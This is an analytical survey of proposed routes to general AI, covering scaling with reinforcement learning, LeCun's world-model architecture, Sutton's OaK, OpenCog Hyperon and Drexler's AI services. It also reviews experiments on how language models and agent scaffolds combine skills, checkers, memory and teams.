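DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a recipe for the reinforcement learning stage in January 2025. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward r. The training signal for an answer is

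advantage = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer slightly more likely and every token of the wrong ones slightly less likely. An early version of DeepSeek's R1 model, trained this way without worked examples, improved its score from 15.6% to 71.0% on a set of American school competition problems.

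Sutskever pointed out to Patel that a model learns a long task slowly if only its final solution is scored. The model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and it learns nothing until then. That score then applies to every step, useful or not. A value function would help by estimating along the way how well things are going. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows before the game ends that something went wrong.

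The recipe also doesn't specify what to train on. Pretraining uses all the available text, but for reinforcement learning somebody has to build each task. Sutskever has heard that every company has a team doing this, and he suspects that these teams take their ideas from the benchmarks they want to score well on. He compares the resulting models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and thinks another student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

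The fullest public account of the second half of the plan is "Situational Awareness", a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He projected that computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each keep improving about threefold a year, with further gains from tools and better ways of using the models. On that basis he thought models could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, who might make a decade's progress in a year. He conceded that a shortage of training text might upset the projection, and that the automated researchers might not have enough computing power for their experiments. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Sam Altman said the company "may totally fail at this goal".

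If general AI requires an idea that nobody has had, this plan relies on the automated researcher to have it. Deutsch could reply that a program able to do that would already be a general AI, so the plan assumes what it is supposed to produce. That would be right if all AI research depended on such ideas, but much of it consists of trying a variation and measuring whether the network learns better. A machine could be very good at that without being able to explain dark matter, so the plan is not circular. However, nobody has shown that a long series of measurable improvements leads to an AI with the breadth of human intelligence.

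### Hassabis's list of missing abilities

Demis Hassabis suspects that scaling won't be enough. In January 2026 he said that general AI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). His candidates were continual learning, better memory, context windows (the text a model can take into account at one time) that keep only what is important, and better long-term reasoning and planning. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* adds world models to the list, citing a podcast. Hassabis is sure that large models like Gemini will be a key component, but not whether they will be the whole system.

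Continual learning is hard because a network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so training it on something new can damage an old skill. Companies avoid this problem by freezing the weights after training. The model can still use information it looks up during a conversation, but that information is lost by the next one unless other software saves it.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a method for making lasting changes to a model as it works "has not been cracked yet". He said DeepMind's best work on the problem was AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself and kept building on what it knew. He would like to combine that approach with large models. But games have fixed rules and a clear result, and he doesn't know whether the technique will carry over to the "messy real world".

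One objection is that Hassabis has named continual learning as a missing module without publicly explaining how to build it. The Wright brothers recognised that control was the unsolved part of flight, and they also built a mechanism for it, which twisted the wings to keep the aircraft level.

For memory, other researchers at Google have gone further. In a design called Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues published at the end of 2024, a small extra network M goes on learning while the main model is in use. For each token, the main model computes a cue k and some information v to store under it, and M changes its weights to reduce

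‖M(k) − v‖²

which is the gap between what it recalls and what it should have recalled. A big gap produces a big change, so surprising information leaves a stronger trace, and a separate term makes old memories fade. Titans could find a single fact in a text of more than two million tokens. That is real progress on remembering a long document, though a long way from an apprentice's ability to get better at a job over several years.

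The list keeps changing. In January 2025 Hassabis had named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. In December 2026, now chairman of Google DeepMind, he told an audience at MIT that two things were missing, consistency and originality, according to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈：我们已行至“奇点的山脚下”，距离AGI 可能只剩几年* (2026). He said the systems still get basic questions wrong and can't yet come up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 guess about how the prime numbers are distributed.

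A list like this should change as researchers solve the items on it, but nobody should treat any one version as a complete list of parts. The newest item, originality, is also the hardest to work on because it has no routine test. Engineers can test continual learning by teaching a model something new and checking whether it still remembers the old material. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Hassabis has shortened his forecast from between five and ten years to two or three. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that his company still has technical limits to overcome.

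### What Sutskever declined to explain

The transcript of Patel's November 2025 interview confirms Davies's complaint that Sutskever wouldn't explain how machines could learn as people do. Sutskever told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt.

Shortly before declining to answer, he touched on mechanism, suggesting that a teenage driver has a robust value function and can sense immediately how badly the drive is going. He suggested that evolution may have built this sense into our emotions. He described a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks.

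Value functions can't be the missing mechanism, though, because Sutskever had already said that anything you can do with a value function you can do without one, "just more slowly". If so, they would speed up present training but would not explain why people generalise better. He also offered people as proof that such learning is possible, which is a good argument that a solution exists but doesn't show what it is. He allowed that human neurons might do more computing than we think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce.

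Later in the conversation he said that present methods will "go some distance and then peter out". He said of the real thing, "The 'It' we don't know how to build". The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is investigating whether some ideas work. He hopes to make something like a very bright fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. This is a specification of what to build, and a rather good one, because it emphasizes learning instead of a finished store of skills.

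Davies is right that Sutskever gave no mechanism. But the interview is evidence only about one company's secret research, and others have published their plans.

### LeCun's six modules

LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, set out a design in a 2022 paper called "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". He wanted machines that learn mostly by watching, as young animals seem to, and that plan by imagining what would happen. Slides by LeCun (2023) give each module one line:

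- **Perception** estimates the present state of the world.
- The **world model** predicts future states.
- The **cost** module computes "discomfort".
- The **actor** looks for the best sequence of actions.
- **Short-term memory** stores states and their costs.
- The **configurator** sets up the other modules for the task.

Suppose a robot has to move a cup to a shelf. Perception turns the camera image into a list of numbers, s₀. The actor proposes some movements, a₀, a₁ and so on, and the world model predicts the state after each one. The cost module gives a high number to states in which the cup is far from the shelf or in pieces. The actor then adjusts the movements to make the total as small as possible:

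minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = World model(sₜ, aₜ)

The robot makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process. It can do this without trial and error in the kitchen if the world model is accurate.

Meta AI explains that the modules are meant to be differentiable, so each can compute how a small change in its input would affect an objective and pass that information back to the module before it. The actor can then calculate which way to adjust a movement instead of trying changes at random. Differentiability also answers Brooks's old objection to separate modules for perception and action, because training can shape what passes between them.

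LeCun would train the world model on video. One network turns what has happened so far into a short list of numbers, another does the same for what happens next, and a third tries to predict the second list from the first. He calls this a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It doesn't predict every pixel, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move and it seldom matters. If the first two networks always produced zeros, the third could predict perfectly without any of them learning anything about the video. To prevent this, LeCun adds penalties to the training objective for outputs that are constant or repeat one another.

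*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an outside analysis, notes that more than half the body of LeCun's paper concerns the world model. The configurator gets much less attention, although it has to split unfamiliar tasks into steps. LeCun left open how it would learn to do this, so the plan does little more than name the component that would do the reasoning. An early news report, *Yann LeCun has a bold new vision for the future of AI* (2022), concluded that he "raises as many questions as he answers".

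LeCun's group at Meta has since built the best-described parts. Their model V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. V-JEPA 2 moved a cup to a new place in about 80% of attempts and a box in about 65%. But people did the configurator's job in these tasks, by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the hand holding the cup. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models further.

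His case against language models is weaker than his case for world models. He argues that if a model has a probability e of making a mistake at each token, its chance of getting n tokens right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, a 500-token answer would be free of mistakes less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that models never correct them. The long computer-checked proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this argument.

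### Reward and experience

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed a simpler plan in "Reward is enough" (2021). They conjectured that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learner in a sufficiently rich environment would develop general intelligence without anyone designing its abilities separately, because pursuing one goal can require many abilities. For example, a squirrel that wants to eat all winter has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and work out whether another squirrel is watching. The researchers acknowledged that they could not guarantee how much experience the learner would need.

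The strongest objection is that a reward objective does not include a method for reaching it. A shopkeeper who wants to maximise profit knows what success would be but still has to decide what to stock. The conjecture may be true of squirrels and still be of little use to an engineer, because squirrels inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. AIXI has a much more exact formula but a similar weakness.

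In slides from April 2022, LeCun (2022) quantified this objection by estimating how much information each kind of training supplies. An occasional reward gives "a few bits for some samples", a human label for an example gives between 10 and 10,000 bits, and predicting missing parts of a video gives millions. A robot that works all day for a single pass or fail learns at most one bit from the result. Because rewards supply so little information, reinforcement learning now usually comes after pretraining, once the model already does sensible things often enough to earn some reward.

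Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) partly accepts this. They allow an agent to begin with human data but expect most of its knowledge to come from its own experience. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more, with a proof checker supplying the reward. They want agents that act over months or years and earn rewards from measurements of the world instead of people's opinions of an answer. For a user who wanted to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. A separate network would choose the combination and adjust it when the user was unhappy.

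This plan is more specific than "Reward is enough", but it works best where somebody can quickly measure success. A proof checker takes seconds, while testing a new theory of dark matter might mean waiting decades for a telescope.

Sutton's OaK architecture, which he presented in August 2025, tries to say what the agent should do while it waits. The name stands for options and knowledge. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to a door until you reach it. The agent would run this cycle continuously:

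1. Learn which actions bring reward.
2. Invent new features, which are descriptions of the situation such as "the door is open".
3. Rank the features by how useful they have been.
4. Turn each highly ranked feature into a subproblem: make that feature true without giving up too much reward on the way.
5. Learn an option that solves the subproblem.
6. Learn to predict where the option leads and how much reward comes with it.
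7. Plan with those predictions, and discard whatever turns out to be useless.

A robot that had learned to open doors could plan a route in terms of doors instead of individual wheel movements. Its options would lead to further features, which would lead to further subproblems. In OaK, the machine sets its own subproblems, which Deutsch says present systems don't do. All of them serve the original reward, however, so the agent could not decide to stop pursuing it.

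Sutton acknowledges that important parts don't exist yet. The first is a neural network that can go on learning indefinitely. He and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. It got about 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, no better than a very simple model. Continually resetting a few little-used units largely prevented the decline in their experiments. The other missing part is a good method for inventing features. That gap is more serious, because asking for a way to invent new features is close to asking for a way to make conjectures.

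### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel's plan puts in much more of the structure by hand. In 2023, he and a large team described OpenCog Hyperon as a rewrite of OpenCog, a project he had started fifteen years earlier. Hyperon is centred on a shared store called the Atomspace, a network whose links can join any number of items and can themselves be joined by other links. It holds facts, goals, memories and programs. Programmers use a language called MeTTa, in which each program is also part of the network, so one program can inspect or rewrite another.

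Several kinds of AI work on this store at once, including neural networks, an evolutionary program-writer and a system for uncertain logic. The logic gives each statement a strength between 0 and 1. From "A is B" and "B is C", it estimates the strength of "A is C":

s(AC) = s(AB) × s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Suppose 20% of people in a town cycle and 15% own a bicycle lock, including half of all cyclists. If 80% of a school's pupils cycle, the formula estimates the share of pupils who own a lock as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.15 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 41%. It assumes that the pupils are otherwise like everyone else, which may be wrong.

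One such step is easy, but a store with a million statements allows about a trillion pairs, and nearly all of them produce nothing useful. Goertzel's answer is "cognitive synergy", in which the other methods should help when one gets stuck. This gives Hyperon many ways to respond to getting stuck, where Soar had only one. A neural network might suggest which statements are relevant, and a scheme modelled on an economy gives more attention to items that have recently been useful.

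Unlike a single network, the system also has a separate objective for each method, and as a whole it pursues whatever goals its developers or its experience put in the store. Goertzel's team has released working software, so other people can build on the design and find its faults. The 2023 paper describes its cognitive models as experiments on a "hopeful path". The main thing still unproved is whether synergy appears at scale, a gap Goertzel identified in 2012 when he named integration as one of the obstacles to general AI. The public demonstrations have been small compared with what language models do. Hyperon has had far less money and computing, so this doesn't refute the idea, but it gives little reason yet to think that the methods strengthen one another as he hopes.

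### Generality from many specialised systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that nobody needs to build a general agent. Companies already sell AI as services, such as translation and image recognition. If they keep adding services, including the service of developing new services, the collection will eventually do everything that a general AI would do. In Drexler's slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a comprehensive range of services takes the place of the generality in AGI.

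He also suggested how the parts could join. A network would turn each task into a list of numbers, q, and each service into another list, k. The closest service is the one with the highest value of

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

A task at (3, 4) would score 0.96 with a service at (4, 3) and 0 with one at (−4, 3), so the first service would get the task. Real lists would have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The transformer's attention formula matches tokens in a similar way, and Drexler points out that engineers had already used such matching to search billions of products.

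He pictures the services as tiles on a floor, with gaps where no service can do the job. When a task falls into a gap, a system that specialises in quick learning trains a new service. If that fails, a slower system that uses more resources does research to find a suitable architecture. He argues that this research can be automated because AI will gradually be able to do every human task, and AI research consists of human tasks.

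Nearly all of the dispute is about the first premise. Drexler acknowledges that new kinds of search, fundamental innovations in architecture and the definition of tasks would depend on human insight "for some time to come". He also expected separate systems for separate services. A few weeks later OpenAI introduced GPT-2, whose successors could translate, summarise and write programs with a single set of weights. This is evidence for his claim that broad services were coming and against his claim that they would come from narrow components.

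*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) revives this idea in a new form. It suggests that general AI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general. For example, one agent could produce a financial report by having a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth write code to analyse the trends, and then combining the results. Common protocols already let agents from different companies find each other and exchange work. Specialised agents would do most of the work, because a business has little reason to pay for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

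Tomašev and colleagues, who are safety researchers, warn that a general system might emerge from a market of agents without anyone intending it or noticing, but they give no plan for building one. To detect such a system, they propose looking for networks that routinely solve a wide enough range of problems that no member could solve alone. They describe how the agents would organise themselves, and how anyone could influence this, as a "key open problem". *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how agents settle into different roles. It suggests that the quality of the members matters a good deal: "crude agents sustain a coder and a reviewer, not an organization."

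In the financial report example, the group can do something that no member can do alone, so combining agents does produce new abilities. But some agent could already do each step, and the designer knew what the steps were. Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to a research institute that solves problems too broad for any one scholar, but the members of an institute are people, who are already general intelligences. If the group meets a problem that nobody knows how to divide up, some agent has to work out how. LeCun assigns that job to the configurator, and Sutton assigns it to the invention of features.

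Language models may already supply some of this ability. People routinely ask them to break a job into steps, and the models often do it well. If so, the patchwork plan would be more practical than Drexler's original, but also less of an alternative to scaling, since its most important component would be a large general model.

### The case against generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues argue that general AI is the wrong goal. Evolution, they say, made people good at a limited set of tasks that helped our ancestors survive, and we seem general only because we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess by any standard except the human one, because a cheap program beats him easily.

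Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that specialists will always have an advantage. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method does best on every possible problem. A system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, and training on one task can damage performance on another. AlphaFold did so well on proteins partly because it was built only for that task. They therefore doubt that the best system for predicting protein structures would also be the best at folding laundry.

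Instead, they propose an intelligence that can learn to beat people at anything people do, and can also learn useful things that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. To build it, they favour learning from unlabelled data, world models and a variety of architectures, but they don't insist on a particular design.

Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say human brains could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so in practice we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but a machine with only human breadth could still learn fields as different as plumbing and contract law.

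The no free lunch theorems also support specialists less than they seem to. They average over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern, while the problems people care about share a great deal of structure. For example, understanding English helps with both law and plumbing manuals. In the Gato experiments, broad training helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so any loss from breadth has to be measured case by case. The economic argument for specialists is sounder. Sutskever made it too, telling Patel that "competition loves specialization" and that different companies might apply their learning machines to different trades.

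A machine that could quickly learn to exceed people at *any* human task would be a general AI by most definitions, most of which demand less. The proposal shifts the emphasis from what a system can do to how fast it can learn, as Chollet and Sutskever also do. But the difficult question remains, because nobody yet knows how to build a learner that adapts so well.

### The plans compared

DeepSeek's training recipe, the published parts of LeCun's design and Goertzel's software are concrete enough for other people to try, and in some respects they have publicly failed. Concrete proposals therefore exist, but that does not show that any of them will reach general AI. "Reward is enough" and Hassabis's list are not specific enough to try, and OaK will not be until someone can write the program that invents features. The patchwork idea is mainly a prediction about what a market will produce.

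| Plan | What people would build | Data | Objective | How the parts join | Step its authors admit is unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, then automated research | A large language model with tools, then AI researchers | Text, then tasks with checkable answers | Predict the next token, then earn reward | Mostly inside one network, with a scaffold around it | Automating research, with limited text and computing |
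| Hassabis's additions | The same, plus lasting learning, memory, planning and world models | Also experience in use | Not specified for the whole system | Large models at the centre, perhaps in a hybrid | Continual learning, consistency and originality |
| LeCun's architecture | Six modules around a world model | Mainly video, then records of actions | Predict abstract states, then minimise cost | Modules pass learned numbers and error signals | How the configurator learns to split up a task |
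| "Era of Experience" and OaK | An agent that never stops learning | Its own experience, perhaps after human data | Maximise reward | Features lead to subproblems, options and plans | Lasting learning in deep networks, and inventing features |
| OpenCog Hyperon | Many AI methods around one store of knowledge | Facts, programs and experience | Several, depending on the method and goal | All methods read and change the same store | Making the methods help one another at scale |
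| AI services and patchwork AGI | A market or network of specialised systems | Different for each system | Different for each system | Matching, delegation and common protocols | New architectures and task definitions (Drexler), and how agents organise themselves (Tomašev and colleagues) |

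## Experiments on combining skills and components

Every published plan needs parts to work together. A language model has to combine skills it learned separately, and a scaffold or a market of agents has to combine whole programs. Researchers have tested both kinds of combination.

### Long multiplication and other chains of steps

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested language models on three kinds of problem that a person can solve by repeating a few simple operations: long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest total without taking two adjacent numbers. Long multiplication, for example, needs only one-digit products, sums and carries. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right.

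To test whether the models just needed more training, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on fully worked solutions didn't fix this, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of their correct final answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. Correct answers were also more common when the training data contained the same partial calculations. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly matching patterns they had seen, not carrying out the procedure.

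They also proved a limit for long chains. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a later step puts a wrong result right with probability at most c. As the chain gets longer, the chance of a correct answer falls towards a ceiling of

c / (c + ε)

With ε at 5% and c at 1%, the ceiling is 17%. Dziri and colleagues thought c would be tiny, because a model that had made a mistake would recover only by luck. But if a model noticed and repaired its mistakes, c might be 80%, and the ceiling would be 94%. The proof is correct, but how much it limits a real system depends on how well that system recovers from mistakes.

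### Learning to combine by trial and error

GPT-3 learned multiplication in these experiments by imitating correct answers. Later models also learn by reinforcement. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One of them, func_16, removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "balloon" into "balon". If a second function reversed the string, applying both would give "nolab".

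Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, first learned each function separately, until it could apply a function such as func_16 from its name alone. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained some copies of the model on single functions and others on pairs, rewarding only the right final string. The test problems used different functions from the practice pairs, so no copy could succeed by remembering a pair.

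| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

The copy in the first row got about 90% of single functions right. If errors on single functions were its only problem, it should have solved roughly 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. But it couldn't combine them, and in more than half of its failures on three-function problems, it ignored the combination altogether. The copy that practised pairs never made that mistake. Its most common error was getting one of the functions wrong, and it solved about 15% of four-function problems, up from 1%.

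The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 13 from 2, 3 and 7. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills solved 17% of three-number problems. After reinforcement learning on string problems that included pairs, it solved 35%, although it had no reinforcement learning on Countdown. It solved only about 6% of four-number problems. A copy that had trained on the string pairs but never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

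Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman got a less encouraging result in *Select and Improve* (2026). They trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to do arithmetic with renamed numbers, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The model improved a great deal if it had already been trained on worked chains of two, but not at all if it had been trained only on separate problems.

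The two results may differ because training started at different points. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes earns a reward. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model occasionally got right, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to longer chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. Models trained directly with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A warm-up on combined examples raised accuracy to 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%, on half the token budget. So models can learn to combine skills, but people may have to start them on combinations easy enough to get right occasionally.

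### Why practising the parts is not enough

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training language models on single steps with training them on whole tasks. A single step might be to insert a 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at position 2, giving [1, 2, 4, 3]. A whole task might continue by deleting the first item and inserting a 5, with only the final list required as the answer. Training on whole tasks improved performance on both, while training on single steps did little to improve performance on whole tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) had found a similar weakness when mathematical skills were trained separately.

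The gap was widest when a calculation split into branches and merged again. Models were nearly perfect at the single steps, yet those trained only on single steps fell to almost zero on larger whole tasks. He and colleagues explain this with a bound:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on practised single steps. C is at least the number of steps, and it is large when the whole task leads to situations that were rare in practice, as can happen when each skill was practised on its own. If ε is 1% and practice perfectly covered all twenty steps of a task, C is 20 and the model fails at most 20% of the time. If one of those situations was ten times rarer in practice than in the task, C rises to 200 and the bound, now 200%, guarantees nothing.

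Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that string functions and lists are a long way from ordinary reasoning. *Composition-RL* (2026) comes somewhat closer, because it joins existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

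Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models could solve Countdown problems whose solutions had a structure they had not practised. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) first, and stayed unreliable on lopsided ones such as a − (b × (c + d)).

Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, would regard all this training as a patch. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, but nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this ability. They compare methods that produce it to the extra assumption Ptolemy needed to keep Mercury and Venus near the Sun in an Earth-centred astronomy. They are right that a transformer permits systematic combination without ensuring it. That is a serious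 objection to the transformer as a theory of thought, but a weaker one to building things with it, since astronomers used Ptolemy's system to predict the positions of the planets for more than a thousand years.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

A system that can combine steps correctly can still fail at one of them. LeCun's calculation about tokens also applies to larger steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and the mistakes are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. With 95% reliability per step, the chance that all twenty steps succeed is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

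A checker changes the result. Suppose it never rejects a correct step, catches 80% of errors and allows one retry. Out of 1,000 attempts at a step, 950 are right the first time. The checker catches 40 of the 50 errors, and 38 of those 40 retries succeed, so the step now works 988 times in 1,000:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988

Twenty such steps all succeed 0.988²⁰ = 79% of the time. For a hundred steps, the same checker raises the chance that all succeed from 0.6% to 30%.

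| Checker and retry | Reliability of each step | Success over twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95% | 36% |
| Catches 80% of errors, and 95% of retries succeed | 98.8% | 79% |
| The same, but the checker also rejects 10% of correct steps | 98.3% | 71% |
| Catches 80% of errors, but only half of retries succeed | 97% | 54% |
| Catches 80% of errors, but no retry succeeds | 95% | 36% |

The last two rows matter most in practice. Retrying may well fix a one-off error, but a model that has misunderstood the step will probably repeat its mistake, which the checker can report but not correct.

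### Taking scaffolds apart

Engineers test what a checker or a memory contributes to a real scaffold by removing it and rerunning the tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the comparison is fair only if the model, prompt, tasks and token budget stay the same. Even then, the result applies only to that configuration, because components interact.

*Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) did this with an agent that carries out simulated science experiments. One component blocked invalid actions and actions that the agent kept repeating to no effect. The errors it was meant to prevent occurred in no tasks with the component and in 30 without it. Removing it also caused fatal failures in 16 tasks that had previously avoided them, 12 of them at the action the component would have blocked. Removing the agent's memory also increased the number of tasks in which it kept making observations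 whose results it already knew, from 14 to 48.

Retries can also help on tasks other than arithmetic. In *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026), results improved as the system was allowed more rounds of replanning after a failure, up to three. The second round alone raised one score from 0.27 to 0.42.

Memory helps, but more of it isn't always better. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) tested an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots and normally keeps only the last few. On 93 tasks involving several applications, its score fell by 6.6 percentage points when it kept only the latest screenshot, and by 5.5 when it kept them all. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), removing the memory of past attempts lowered the average score from 83.1 to 77.3. Keeping the memory but replacing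 the tailored rules for updating it with generic ones lowered the score more, to 73.4.

The evidence on planning is mixed. On formal planning problems, *M-Plan* (2026) reports that its full system succeeded 52.8% of the time and did worse when it lacked any one of several planning aids or access to old plans. *SHarP* (2026), which tested modules in existing scaffolds, found no clear loss when a shopping agent worked without its initial plan. The agent scored 73.7 without the plan and 66.0 without a check of the shopping cart, but only the loss from removing the cart check was statistically significant (p = 0.033).

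A check can also be useful without helping the agent finish more tasks. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), removing a layer that approved the agent's code did not change the completion rate, but the agent broke more rules.

I would not put much weight on any one of these figures. Several of the tests ran each configuration only once, so a difference of two or three tasks could be chance. The screenshot agent, for example, lost only 2 points over 49 tasks when it stopped checking the results of its actions. Designers also tend to publish systems whose components seem to help. Still, removing memory or checks lowered performance in quite different systems, and in the science agent, removing a component brought back the errors it had been preventing.

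### When a team does better than one agent

Adding more agents is a different matter from adding a memory or a checker, because the agents have to divide the work and share what they find. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an *independent* team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
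- In a *centralised* team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate with one another.
- A *hybrid* team has a coordinator and some direct discussion.

The researchers ran 260 combinations of task, model and team, with the same prompts and tools and a matched amount of computing. Each member of a larger team therefore had less computing. The table gives the single agent's average success and the relative change for two of the teams.

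| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In finance, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

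The agents' logs show why the extremes occurred. To analyse a merger, one agent could read the news and regulations, a second could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations, while a single agent searched one source after another and didn't cover enough ground. Making a wall in Minecraft takes only three actions: look up the recipe, put the stone on the grid, and craft. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting, and it used up its computing on messages the job didn't need.

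Kim and colleagues estimate that using a team of agents starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because decentralised teams improved office work by 5.6% when a single agent already managed 63%, and adding a coordinator made command-line work worse from a much lower starting point. Their full formula explains about 37% of the variation in performance, but it picks the best arrangement for 87% of the cases they held back.

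They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures create. The teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Coordination also uses tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of agents building applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose.

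The finance result shows that several agents can achieve more than a single agent with the same amount of computing. But a major reason for using very large teams, as researchers have recently done in mathematics, is that they can use far more computing than one agent could, and a comparison that holds computing equal doesn't test this. Each team's members also came from the same family of general language models, so the results provide little evidence about whether a "patchwork" of narrow specialists could become a general AI.

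### New ability or better use of old ability

A retry gives a model another chance to do something it can already do. If the model could never do one of the twenty steps, overall success would be zero however good the checker was. Reinforcement learning might work in much the same way, by turning a good answer the model rarely gives into one it usually gives.

Researchers test this by letting the original model try each problem many times. On easy string problems, Yuan and colleagues found that the trained model's lead shrank as both models made more attempts, so training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On hard problems the lead grew. For chains of five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

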